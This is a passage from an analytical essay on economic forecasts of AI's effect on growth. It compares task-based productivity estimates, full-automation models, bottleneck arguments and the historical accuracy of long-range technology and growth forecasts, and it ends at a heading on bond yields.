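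## Growth projections built from economic models

The median economist surveyed by Karger and colleagues forecast growth of 2.5% a year for the late 2040s. Unlike a survey answer, an economic model makes the assumptions behind its forecast explicit. Projections from models of AI vary even more than the survey forecasts, from about 2% growth a year to more than 30%.

Economists mostly use one of two approaches. In task-based accounting, they add up what AI saves on each kind of work and usually find a gain of a few per cent spread over decades. In full-automation models, machines eventually replace people at all work, including research, and growth keeps accelerating.

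### Adding up the savings

If a task accounts for 10% of an economy's costs and becomes 20% cheaper, the economy can produce about 2% more with the same resources. Economists call this rule Hulten's theorem. Applied to AI, it gives

gain in total factor productivity = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving

where total factor productivity is output per unit of labour and capital combined.

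The economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known calculation of this kind in 2024. He estimated that about 20% of the economy's work was exposed to AI and that companies would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of that work, or 4.6% of the total, within ten years. AI would cut the total cost of those tasks by 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.1% a year.

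These inputs describe early AI. The savings come from experiments with the first generation of chatbots, and the 23% comes from a study of software that interprets images. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, apply the same formula to newer data. (Anthropic's own institute published the paper.) They estimate that by mid-2026 AI affected 14% of the economy's tasks, weighted by pay. People used it for only about a tenth of the instances of those tasks, as if a lawyer used it to review one contract in ten. Each use cut costs by roughly 30%, which is a gain of 0.35 in the logarithms that the formula needs. Labour receives 60% of income, so the gain so far is about

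0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.35 = 0.3%

If AI improved no further but people used it every time they did one of those tasks, the gain would be ten times larger, at about 3%, which is more than four times Acemoglu's figure.

Korinek and colleagues don't hold them fixed. They describe three scenarios for 2030, to which they attach no probabilities.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
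| Share of instances done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving per use | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Productivity gain, by the formula | 0.7% | 3.2% | 14.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
| GDP growth in 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

GDP rises by more than productivity because companies also build more machines to do the automated work.

The productivity gain is twenty times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, although no single input is more than three times as large. Economists can therefore disagree by a factor of ten or more using the same simple formula, even if none of them assumes that AI speeds up research. Two of Acemoglu's critics, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, had already shown this on a smaller scale when they changed some of his 2024 inputs and got a gain of about 0.7 percentage points a year.

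Growth of 15.4% also can't last in this model. AI affects only office and professional work, which employs 62% of workers, so growth slows once AI has spread through it. If GDP ended up 32% higher and then grew at its old rate, average growth over thirty years would be only about 0.9 percentage points higher than without AI. With σ of 1 in the Ramsey rule, that would add only about 0.9 points to a 30-year real yield, even if growth were very fast for a year or two.

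The formula is easy to misuse. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports experiments on consultants, analysts and managers, and projects from them that AI will make people 175% more productive at the tasks it can do, on average over the next decade. Multiplying this by 19.9% of tasks and a labour share of 57% gives a gain of about 20%. But someone who is 175% more productive still needs 36% of the original time, so the time saved is 64%, and using that figure instead lowers the gain to about 7%. The calculation also omits Acemoglu's 23%, so it assumes that companies will use AI wherever they can. Including that factor lowers the gain to 1.7%.

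### Projections to 2055 and 2075

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, has made one of the few projections of this kind that cover as many years as a 30- or 50-year bond. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, uses Acemoglu's method but starts with 40% of the economy exposed to AI instead of 20%.

Most of that difference comes from how the two economists read one category in an earlier study, which sorted tasks by how much of each AI could do. Acemoglu took the middle category to mean tasks of which AI could do exactly half, and left it out. Arnon includes it, pointing out that the study defined it as tasks of which AI could do 50% to 90%.

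Arnon keeps Acemoglu's 23%, so AI affects just under 10% of GDP at first. This share rises to about 15% over two decades, while the average saving on labour costs rises from 25% to 40%. Companies adopt AI at a pace based on earlier technologies such as personal computers and cloud computing. With a labour share of 57%, the eventual gain is roughly

0.15 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 3.4%

which is close to the published results.

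| Year | Productivity and GDP compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| 2035 | 1.5% higher |
| 2055 | Nearly 3% higher |
| 2075 | 3.7% higher |

AI's contribution to annual growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in the early 2030s. After companies have finished adopting it, the contribution falls to less than 0.04 points a year. This remaining growth comes from workers and spending shifting towards industries where productivity rises faster anyway. AI adds about 0.1 points a year on average over the thirty years to 2055.

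Arnon assumes that AI will save more on each task as it improves, but keeps the list of tasks it can do fixed through 2075. Arnon also leaves out new products and any effect of AI on innovation. This approach may be sensible for projecting the effects of 2025's AI, but as a forecast for 2055 it assumes that AI stops learning new kinds of work, which accounts for much of the small result. Arnon warns that better data or better AI could change the estimates significantly.

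The Congressional Budget Office has been about as cautious. In its latest ten-year outlook, CBO (2026) expects productivity to grow faster as generative AI spreads, but the number of workers to grow slowly as the population ages. AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* puts the AI adjustment at 0.1 percentage points for 2026 to 2036, in a forecast of 1.8% total growth a year. If the adjustment applies every year, the economy would be about 1% larger in 2036 than it would be without AI.

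In 2025 the office also published eight alternative long-run projections. In one, productivity grows 0.5 percentage points faster each year, and federal debt reaches 113% of GDP by 2055 instead of 156%, according to The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025). Over thirty years, that faster growth would raise output about five times as much as AI does in Arnon's projection.

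Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI growth extended*, lists similar estimates from other institutions. An International Monetary Fund paper puts AI's contribution at about 0.2 percentage points a year, and an OECD paper puts it at 0.4 to 1.3 points. In 2023, economists at Goldman Sachs thought AI could raise US labour productivity growth by 1.5 points a year for a decade after most companies had adopted it. Even an increase of that size would fall far short of explosive growth.

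### When machines can do all the work

For economic growth to reach 30% a year, the gains from AI have to lead to further gains. Tom Davidson's 2021 report, the source of the 30% threshold for explosive growth, explains how this could happen. For most of history, more people had more ideas, those ideas helped produce more food, and more food supported more people, so growth slowly accelerated. This feedback loop broke when richer parents began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because a richer economy can build more machines that do the work of people, even if its population stays the same.

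Ordinary investment can't do this. A bakery that buys a second oven for the same baker gets less extra bread from it than from the first, and even less from a third. If machines can also do the baker's job, the owner can keep doubling the whole bakery.

Suppose $100 of capital produces $40 of output a year, owners invest a fifth of that output, and 5% of the capital wears out each year. These values are typical of rich economies. The owners add $8 of new capital and lose $5 of the old, so capital grows by 3% a year. If capital can do all the work, output also grows by 3% a year for as long as the owners keep investing at that rate.

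So full automation alone doesn't produce a boom. For output to grow by 30% immediately, $100 of capital would have to produce $175 a year instead of $40. But if machines also improve, so that the same capital produces 3% more each year, annual growth in output rises from about 6% in the first year to 17% after thirty years and 33% after fifty. Growth speeds up because better machines bring in more income, which their owners invest in more machines.

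Automating research can bring an AI-driven boom sooner. At present, the number of researchers grows slowly and new ideas get harder to find. Korinek and colleagues use estimates that doubling research effort raises the stock of ideas by only about 27% in the long run. But if AI does the research, effort can double whenever the economy does. Each doubling then improves the machines, which makes the next doubling faster.

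The timing depends on how soon AI can do the remaining work. *GATE* (2025), a model by the research group Epoch AI, ties this to effective compute, computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Each tenfold increase allows AI to do more of the economy's tasks, until AI trained with enough compute can do essentially all of them. Davidson built a later model on the same assumption.

Nobody knows how much compute full automation would take, but if compute is the only obstacle, even enormous uncertainty about the amount may not change the date much. With effective compute growing tenfold every year, full automation is six years away if it needs a million times more than today, and twelve years away if it needs a trillion times more. At a tenfold increase every three years, it would be 18 or 36 years away, so the growth rate of compute can matter as much as the amount required. Compute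 may also not be the only obstacle to automating physical work, where the difficulty could be building good robots rather than training them.

### The hardest tasks to automate

The main objection to these models is that the tasks that remain hard to do limit output. If a lawyer spends half the day drafting contracts and half negotiating them, AI that takes over the drafting lets the lawyer handle at most twice as many contracts, however fast the AI drafts.

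Economists call such tasks bottlenecks or weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) traces the idea to Michael Kremer, who named a theory of economic development after the rubber O-ring whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. The growth economist Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s. Yet Americans' average income has kept growing by about 2% a year, as it has for 150 years.

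Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a formula for the effect of making some tasks completely free:

output multiplies by (1 / (1 − s))^(ε / (1 − ε))

Here s is those tasks' current share of GDP. The elasticity of substitution, ε (epsilon), measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At 0 the economy must combine tasks in fixed proportions, and at 1 no task is essential.

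| ε | Free software (2% of GDP) | Free cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 95% of the economy free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.007 times | 1.14 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times | 20 times |
| 0.75 | 1.06 times | 3.4 times | 8,000 times |

With the ε of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use, unlimited free cognitive work raises output by only about 18%. Conversable Economist reports a similar figure from a journal article by Jones, in which AI replaces half of all inputs and output rises by 19%. That result requires an ε of about 0.2, which implies tighter bottlenecks than 0.3 does.

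These numbers are probably too low for a thirty-year horizon, because the formula keeps the output of all other tasks fixed. It leaves out any work that the people who used to do the cognitive tasks would do instead. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the current workers, the number of workers there would double, and the same production function with ε of 0.3 would give a gain of about 48%. Investors would also build more of the machines that those workers use. Retraining half the workforce would take a long time, but it could plausibly happen within thirty years.

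#### Growth with automated research

Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. They estimate that people did 67% of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 19% in 2023. At that rate, the human share shrinks by about 1.7% a year, halving every four decades.

If this pattern continues, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been with constant growth. That amounts to about 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year from 2020, when the simulation starts, and would raise long-term yields by a similar amount if σ is 1.

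In a second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and the human share initially shrinks by 4% a year. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people always have to do some essential tasks. (An infinite income is impossible, of course. It means that the model stops being a useful description at some point before then.)

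The dates in the fast simulation are too early, because growth starts at 4.2% a year in 2020 and actual growth has been far lower. The slow simulation depends on an uncertain measure of past automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, a step they call "heroic". From its answers, they estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If automation actually happened at half the pace ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

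The results have also changed from draft to draft. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation raised output by 19% by 2060, compared with 13% in the March version. By May, Jones's slides for a talk showed growth in the fast simulation reaching 13% instead of nearly 10%. These revisions are large for two authors using one model, though none turns slow growth into explosive growth.

### Can the bottlenecks be automated?

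In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that a model based on decades of past data leaves out what is new about AI. In Jones and Tonetti's model, each new idea improves machines at all tasks in fixed proportions. But companies have a strong incentive to work on whatever is holding them back. If everything except electrical wiring becomes cheap, electricians become very expensive, and whoever builds a robot electrician makes a fortune.

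Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model. Human labour slows growth in the simulations because it increases slowly and hardly improves. If AI can substitute for human employees, companies can add workers as fast as they can buy computers.

In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor goes further and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. Bayesian Investor accepts most of Jones and Tonetti's framework, expects general-purpose robots to match a typical human worker around 2030, and thinks ε will hardly matter once people are no longer the bottleneck. Energy and other physical constraints would then be the main limits on growth.

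Jones and Tonetti reasonably reply that the incentive to automate scarce work is not new. Such work has always been well paid, and inventors have always tried to automate it. Even so, 150 years of electricity, engines and computers left the growth rate at about 2%. Jones also notes that self-driving cars have taken more than twenty years since the US military sponsored a robot-car race in 2005. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some jobs for several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom and caring for a confused patient at night.

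The historical argument is strong evidence that automating some tasks doesn't speed up growth, but much weaker evidence about automating nearly all of them, because that has never happened. The forecast of robots by 2030 is based mainly on AI's rapid progress at cognitive tasks. The post's author assumes this progress will carry over to physical tasks, which may turn out to be right but is an extrapolation.

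Korinek and colleagues offer a more specific reason to doubt a sudden research-driven boom. Research still needs physical work and its results take decades to accumulate, so even in their extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI. They consider this figure a lower bound because their model omits some of the ways research and automation reinforce each other.

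### What separates 2% from 30%

The two sides disagree less about how growth works than about a few numbers. Jones and Tonetti combine several of them into one, which they call Φ (phi). When total output grows by 1%, it pays for enough research and automation to raise output per person by Φ%. If g is the growth of output per person and n is the growth of the population, steady growth has to satisfy

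g = Φ × (g + n), or g = Φn / (1 − Φ)

The last column uses population growth of 0.2% a year, close to what the surveyed economists' answers imply for the United States in the late 2040s.

| Φ | Long-run growth per person, if n is 1% | If n is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 2% | 0.4% |
| 0.80 | 4% | 0.8% |
| 0.90 | 9% | 1.8% |
| 0.95 | 19% | 3.8% |
| 0.97 | 32% | 6.5% |
| Above 1 | Explodes | Explodes |

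Jones and Tonetti put Φ at 0.95 if past patterns continue and at 2.06 if the whole economy improves like the computer industry. So even the "slow" simulation reaches growth of 19% a year, although that takes more than a century.

Φ depends mainly on the pace of automation and on ε. By their approximation, with ε of 0.3,

Φ = (0.5% + 1.43 × yearly fall in the human share of tasks) / 3%

A fall of 1% a year leads to long-run growth of just under 2%, while a fall of more than 1.75% a year eventually leads to explosive growth. The factor of 1.43 is 1 / (1 − ε), and it rises to 2 if ε is 0.5, the value Korinek and colleagues use. In that case, the historical pace of 1.7% a year already raises Φ to 1.3. Published estimates of ε range from below 1 to above 1, so the data are far from settling this.

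For bonds that mature in the 2050s, the speed of automation over the next few decades matters more than the eventual growth rate. If the human share of tasks keeps falling by 1.7% a year, people will still do about 11% of today's tasks in 2055, and those tasks will limit the output of everything else. At 4% a year, they will do about 5%. If robots can do nearly all essential work by the early 2030s, as Bayesian Investor predicts, human labour will stop being a constraint twenty years before the bonds mature. Korinek and colleagues end their projections in 2030, largely because their model leaves out rapid progress in robots.

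## How accurate past long-range forecasts of technology and growth have been

Nobody can check a growth projection for 2055 until then. The best substitute is the limited record of similar forecasts made decades ago.

Luke Muehlhauser investigated the accuracy of past long-range forecasts on behalf of Open Philanthropy, a funder that makes such forecasts about its own grants. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he reports learning very little, mainly because old forecasts are so hard to score.

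Many past long-range forecasts are too vague to check. A 1964 forecast predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would come into use between 1972 and 1988, without specifying how accurate they had to be. Others are precise enough to check, such as a 1980 projection that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000, which was a few per cent too high. But forecasters rarely attached probabilities to their claims, which makes their record harder to judge. Someone who is right half the time has done badly if they were 90% sure of each prediction, but well if they were 50% sure.

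Forecasters can also score well because the questions were easy. For economic growth, the natural baseline is the past trend, so someone who predicts that the next thirty years will resemble the last thirty can look accurate without any special knowledge of the economy.

Forecasters also often had little reason to care about accuracy. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the most prominent long-range studies later checked how the forecasts had turned out. The recent survey by Karger and colleagues has a milder version of this problem, since its prizes were for insightful explanations rather than accuracy.

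### Scoring 435 old forecasts

Open Philanthropy also funded a systematic check, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), which extracted 769 forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000 and managed to verify 435 of them. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened close enough to the predicted date, usually within 30% of the forecast's length in either direction, which is three years for a ten-year forecast.

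| Subject | Forecasts checked | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 135 | 56 | 41% |
| Natural resources | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| Technology | 128 | 47 | 37% |
| Energy | 32 | 10 | 31% |
| Environment | 24 | 7 | 29% |
| Economy | 91 | 17 | 19% |

Economic forecasts did worst. Mullins suggests this may be partly because more than half of them came from scenario exercises, which generally had a low success rate. But across all subjects, scenarios succeeded 30% of the time, models 38% and quantitative trend analysis 48%. If economic forecasts had succeeded at those rates, about 35% would have been successful, nearly twice the actual share. So the economy seems harder to forecast than most of the other subjects, at least in these documents.

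Forecasts of more than twenty years succeeded 36% of the time, and ten-year forecasts 34%. The scoring rule partly explains the long-range result, which makes it less encouraging for forecasts of the 2050s. A thirty-year forecast could be nine years early or late and still count as a success.

Mullins also finds that expert judgement, with a success rate of 16%, did much worse than trend analysis. Nearly all of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation study, so the result may reflect that study more than experts in general. Muehlhauser found the results as a whole difficult to learn from, and was not convinced by Mullins's baseline of random guesses.

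### Twenty-five-year forecasts of borders and bombs

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided several of these problems by asking for probabilities in advance. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would openly declare, within 5, 10 and 25 years, that it had nuclear weapons. The 1997 group also forecast border changes and secessions.

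The researchers chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions ended in a change.

Each answer received a Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast of something that never happens scores 0.81, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

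Experts' forecasts about nuclear weapons had an average score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for the other forecasters, where lower is more accurate. The experts also beat a simple rule that always predicted the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known at the time. On borders, experts averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that could be due to chance. Errors grew on both topics as forecasts looked further ahead, but they grew two and a half times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons.

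The study is a useful counterexample to the claim that nobody can forecast anything 25 years ahead, but it is very small. It had four nuclear experts in the first group and eleven in the second. Only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed their status, so the experts' success depends heavily on those three. About 65% of all answers were zero, partly because the scale had no option between 0 and 10%.

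Growth in a rich country is a similar slow-moving variable. A jump to 30% a year is different because forecasters have no past rate of occurrence to start from. Forecasters in the study answered one such question, about the use of nuclear weapons in war, but a single question can't show how well people forecast unprecedented events.

Tetlock and colleagues also point out that people tend to underestimate how fast a small yearly risk accumulates, which affects forecasts of AI. Someone who thinks that transformative AI has a 3% chance of arriving each year should give it a 60% chance within thirty years (1 − 0.97³⁰ ≈ 0.60). A survey that asks only about the thirty-year chance may get a much lower answer from the same person.

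### The year 2000, as predicted in 1967

The best-known collection of long-range technology forecasts is a list of one hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, considered "very likely" by the end of the twentieth century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel of technologists and futurists grade the whole list.

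According to Muehlhauser (2016), *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, eight judges independently rated each forecast from 1 for a remarkable success to 5 for "What were they thinking?", and a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45% met that standard. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

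Albright reports that about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in each of the other eight fields, which included transport, health, materials and aerospace.

The overall score depends somewhat on the judge. Andy Hines, who teaches forecasting at the University of Houston, reported on his blog that 49% of the innovations on the same list had clearly arrived by 2000 and another 25% were close. Mullins could verify only 32 forecasts from the book and counted 12 of them as successes.

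By any of these counts, Kahn and Wiener were overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on the list. They also gave a second list of "less likely" innovations, for which they would accept odds as short as five to one in favour, so Muehlhauser infers that they gave each item on the first list a chance of more than 83%.

The economist John Kay discusses the same forecasts in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998). He points out that someone who extrapolated the progress of the mid-1960s in materials, transport, drugs and ways of living would have expected far more than happened. The one large exception was electronics, which changed faster than they would have expected. Kay suspects that this one sector has led people to exaggerate how fast the world is changing, and that the unexciting growth statistics may be right.

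### Official forecasts of US productivity

Growth has also surprised forecasters. US labour productivity (output per hour of work) tends to grow at a steady average rate for a decade or more before that rate shifts. CBO (2023) identifies three such shifts in non-farm businesses since the Second World War.

| Period | Average yearly growth in output per hour |
|---|---|
| 1948–1973 | 2.8% |
| 1974–1996 | about 1.5% |
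| 1997–2005 | just over 3% |
| 2006–2022 | 1.4% |

Forecasters missed all three changes in the productivity trend. In the 1970s most of them assumed that the post-war trend would continue, so their forecasts for the second half of the decade were too optimistic. By the 1990s they had got used to slow growth. When productivity growth sped up in 1997, they underestimated the new trend for the first several years, which is partly why their forecasts of economic growth were too low. Companies were investing heavily in information technology at the time, and the technology was improving faster than before.

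Forecasters then came to expect fast growth. In January 2005 the budget office projected that productivity would grow by about 2.2% a year, while the trustees of Social Security, the US public pension system, assumed 1.45%. Part of that gap arose because the two used different measures, and CEPR (2005), from a Washington think tank, puts the real disagreement at about 0.4 percentage points. In hindsight, the trustees' lower figure looks more accurate.

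The projections economists were comparing two years later show how little warning there was of the slowdown. The slides for *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence* (Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, 2007) list several projections for the whole economy, all made in 2006.

| Forecaster | Years ahead | Productivity growth per year | GDP growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Gordon | 25 | 1.8% | 2.5% |
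| Social Security Administration | 10 | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| CBO | 10 | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| Global Insight | 30 | 2.1% | 2.8% |

Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh saw little evidence that the productivity slowdown would return. The budget office later dated its return to the year before they wrote. Productivity in nonfarm businesses grew by 1.4% a year through 2022, and productivity in the whole economy usually grows more slowly than that. All four forecasts were therefore too high for the first sixteen years. The closest was by Gordon, an economist known for pessimism about new technology.

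The budget office gradually lowered its estimates of potential output, the amount the economy can produce at full employment, as disappointing data came in. In the mid-2000s it expected potential output to grow by 58% between 2000 and 2015. CEPR's *CBO Keeps Revising Down Potential GDP* reports that the estimate for the same period had fallen to 38.5% ten years later. The earlier projection of the 2015 level was therefore 14% higher than the later estimate, even though it was made several years into the period.

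Well-informed people made these errors when forecasting a variable that the government measures every quarter. The budget office thinks such shifts are inherently hard to foresee, because they depend on investment, education and invention, and economists can identify them only several years after they begin.

#### Optimism at the White House

Five-year forecasts of output growth made between 1979 and 2018 typically missed by about a percentage point a year, whether they came from the Congressional Budget Office, the private forecasters in the Blue Chip survey or presidents' administrations. The administrations' forecasts were too high by 0.5 points on average. Those from the other two groups were too high by only 0.1 to 0.2 points on average, because their overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out.

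The White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026) projects growth of 3.0% a year over the eleven years of the federal budget window. CBO (2026) expects potential output to grow by 2.1% a year until 2030 and by 1.8% a year from 2031 to 2036, because it expects productivity growth to slow again. If the White House's forecast is too high by as much as administrations' forecasts usually are, growth would be about 2.5% a year, the same as the median economist's forecast in the survey by Karger and colleagues.

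All of these forecasters were worse at predicting interest rates than growth. The budget office's five-year forecasts of the real rate on three-month Treasury bills were too high by 0.9 percentage points on average.

#### What a missed shift costs over thirty years

How much a shift in the productivity trend affects a long-range forecast depends on whether later shifts offset it. The table shows how forecasts would have turned out if they had assumed, at the end of each period, that its productivity trend would continue. The calculations are illustrative and use the budget office's averages, taking "just over 3%" as 3%.

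| Forecast period | Assumed growth | Actual average | Error in output per hour at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 to 2003 | 2.8% | 1.8% | 32% too high |
| 1996 to 2022 | 1.5% | 2.0% | 11% too low |
| 2005 to 2022 | 3.0% | 1.4% | 30% too high |

The thirty-year forecast made in 1973 missed both the slowdown and the recovery of the late 1990s. These errors partly offset each other, but the forecast was still wrong by one percentage point a year. That error is larger than the 0.8-point gap between the typical official forecast of long-run growth and the median economist's forecast for the late 2040s, so we can't tell from the record which of those two is more sensible.

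### Where 3.5% and 30% fall

Economists have also tried to estimate directly how uncertain long-run growth is. In *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (2018), Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus used an expert survey and a statistical model to forecast growth in world output per person from 2010 to 2100. Their median forecast is 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

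If outcomes follow a bell curve, growth per person has a 90% chance of averaging between 0.3% and 3.9% a year. An average of 3.5% would be in roughly the top tenth of outcomes, which is unlikely but unremarkable. The estimate covers the whole world over 90 years, so it is only a rough guide to thirty years in the United States, but its standard deviation of 1.1 points is close to the hypothetical 1973 forecaster's error.

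Müller, Stock and Watson (2022) applied a purely statistical approach to data on 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. They found very wide uncertainty about growth over the next century, even though combining so many countries narrows the forecast range for each one.

Growth of 30% a year would be about 25 standard deviations above the median forecast of Christensen and colleagues, so a bell curve would give it effectively no chance. This is weak evidence against explosive growth, because a range based mostly on past growth depends on the future economy working in broadly the same way. A model fitted to the thousands of years before the industrial revolution would have ruled out growth of 2% a year per person almost as firmly.

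Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing explosive growth can still accept the statistical range for the case where it doesn't. The 10% and the range are based on different kinds of evidence, and the record of past forecasts helps us judge only the range.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of AI itself have a shorter record, but a fairly consistent one. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and related technologies. The institute has scored the first 38 questions to be settled in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

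Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the average probability that each gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

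The four results aren't independent, because better language models raised all of these scores. The errors in the table are therefore closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. Still, that mistake was about the most important AI trend of the period, and the people with the best general forecasting records were further off.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the two groups' median forecasts were 0.32 and 0.60 million.

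Similarly, the forecasts on Kahn and Wiener's list were much more accurate for information technology than for machines that move or transform matter. Two sets of forecasts aren't enough to establish a rule, but the pattern matters for growth because many of the hardest tasks to automate are physical. Forecasters who have underestimated AI's exam results could still overestimate robots' progress.

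Recent evaluations are more mixed. Todd's comparison, described earlier, also found that most people underestimated progress, but Lifland and Kokotajlo, who were among the boldest forecasters, found that progress in 2025 was slower than in their own *AI 2027* scenario.

Accuracy on short-term questions doesn't settle whose long-term forecasts to believe. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and the institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. Individual participants did not beat a simple extrapolation of current trends, partly because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly. The median of everyone's answers was considerably more accurate than individual answers, but it didn't clearly beat trend extrapolation.

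### From invention to measured productivity

People who underestimated AI are not necessarily underestimating economic growth. Growth depends on how much more the whole economy produces with AI, and test scores measure only what the AI can do.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, and forecasters with specific expertise were no more accurate than those without it.

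In 1967 Kahn and Wiener correctly predicted that businesses would use computers everywhere. Productivity grew by about 1.8% a year over the next 29 years, a full percentage point less than its earlier trend, although someone who believed their forecast might reasonably have expected it to speed up. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity growth sped up ten years later, roughly four decades after companies bought their first computers.

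Electricity took about as long to raise productivity. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but the economic historian Paul David points out in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power in American factories around 1900. The first factories to convert often just replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The bigger gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the work and build cheaper, single-storey factories. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s.

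An engineer in 1890 could therefore have badly underestimated how good electric motors would become and still have overestimated growth over the next twenty years.

AI may spread faster, because people can use it on computers and phones they already own, but companies still have to reorganise their work around it. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 people used AI only about one in ten times they did a task it affects. If the main gains took forty years from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, a boom could still come, but not until the early 2060s, after a 30-year bond sold today matures but well before a 50-year one does.

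The eventual gains from computers were also modest compared with those forecast for AI. Output per hour grew 3% a year instead of 1.5% for nine years, which left it 14% higher than it would otherwise have been.

Forecasters who underestimated AI should revise their growth forecasts according to what they think capable AI would do. Survey answers collected by Karger and colleagues imply that becoming certain of rapid AI progress would add one percentage point to the median economist's growth forecast for the late 2040s and 2.3 points to the median AI expert's. Anyone who thinks such AI would lead to explosive growth should revise much further, but past forecasts provide no test of that belief.

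#### The Brynjolfsson–Gordon bet

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon have bet on whether productivity will accelerate in the 2020s. Brynjolfsson, who expects AI and other digital technologies to raise productivity as companies reorganise around them, wins if US productivity in private nonfarm businesses grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Otherwise Gordon wins. His 25-year forecast from 2006 was the lowest in the table above.

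The bet is still open, and its last three years could decide it. If productivity grew by 2% a year from 2020 to 2026, Brynjolfsson needs a little over 1.3% a year from then on to win. If it grew by 1.6%, he needs almost 2.3%.

The bet's threshold is low for a test of an AI boom. By the budget office's figures, productivity grew by about 1.7% a year from 1974 to 2022, so Brynjolfsson could win with growth close to that average. A win also would not show that AI was responsible, since Carollo and colleagues attribute the recent pickup in productivity mostly to older causes.

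## How well interest rates and share prices have predicted growth

Chow and colleagues call their argument from bond yields "the best existing outside view evidence on AI timelines". That can be true only if yields contain useful information about growth ten, twenty or thirty years ahead. The evidence that they do is thin, and economists disagree about what it shows.

### Real yields and later growth in four countries

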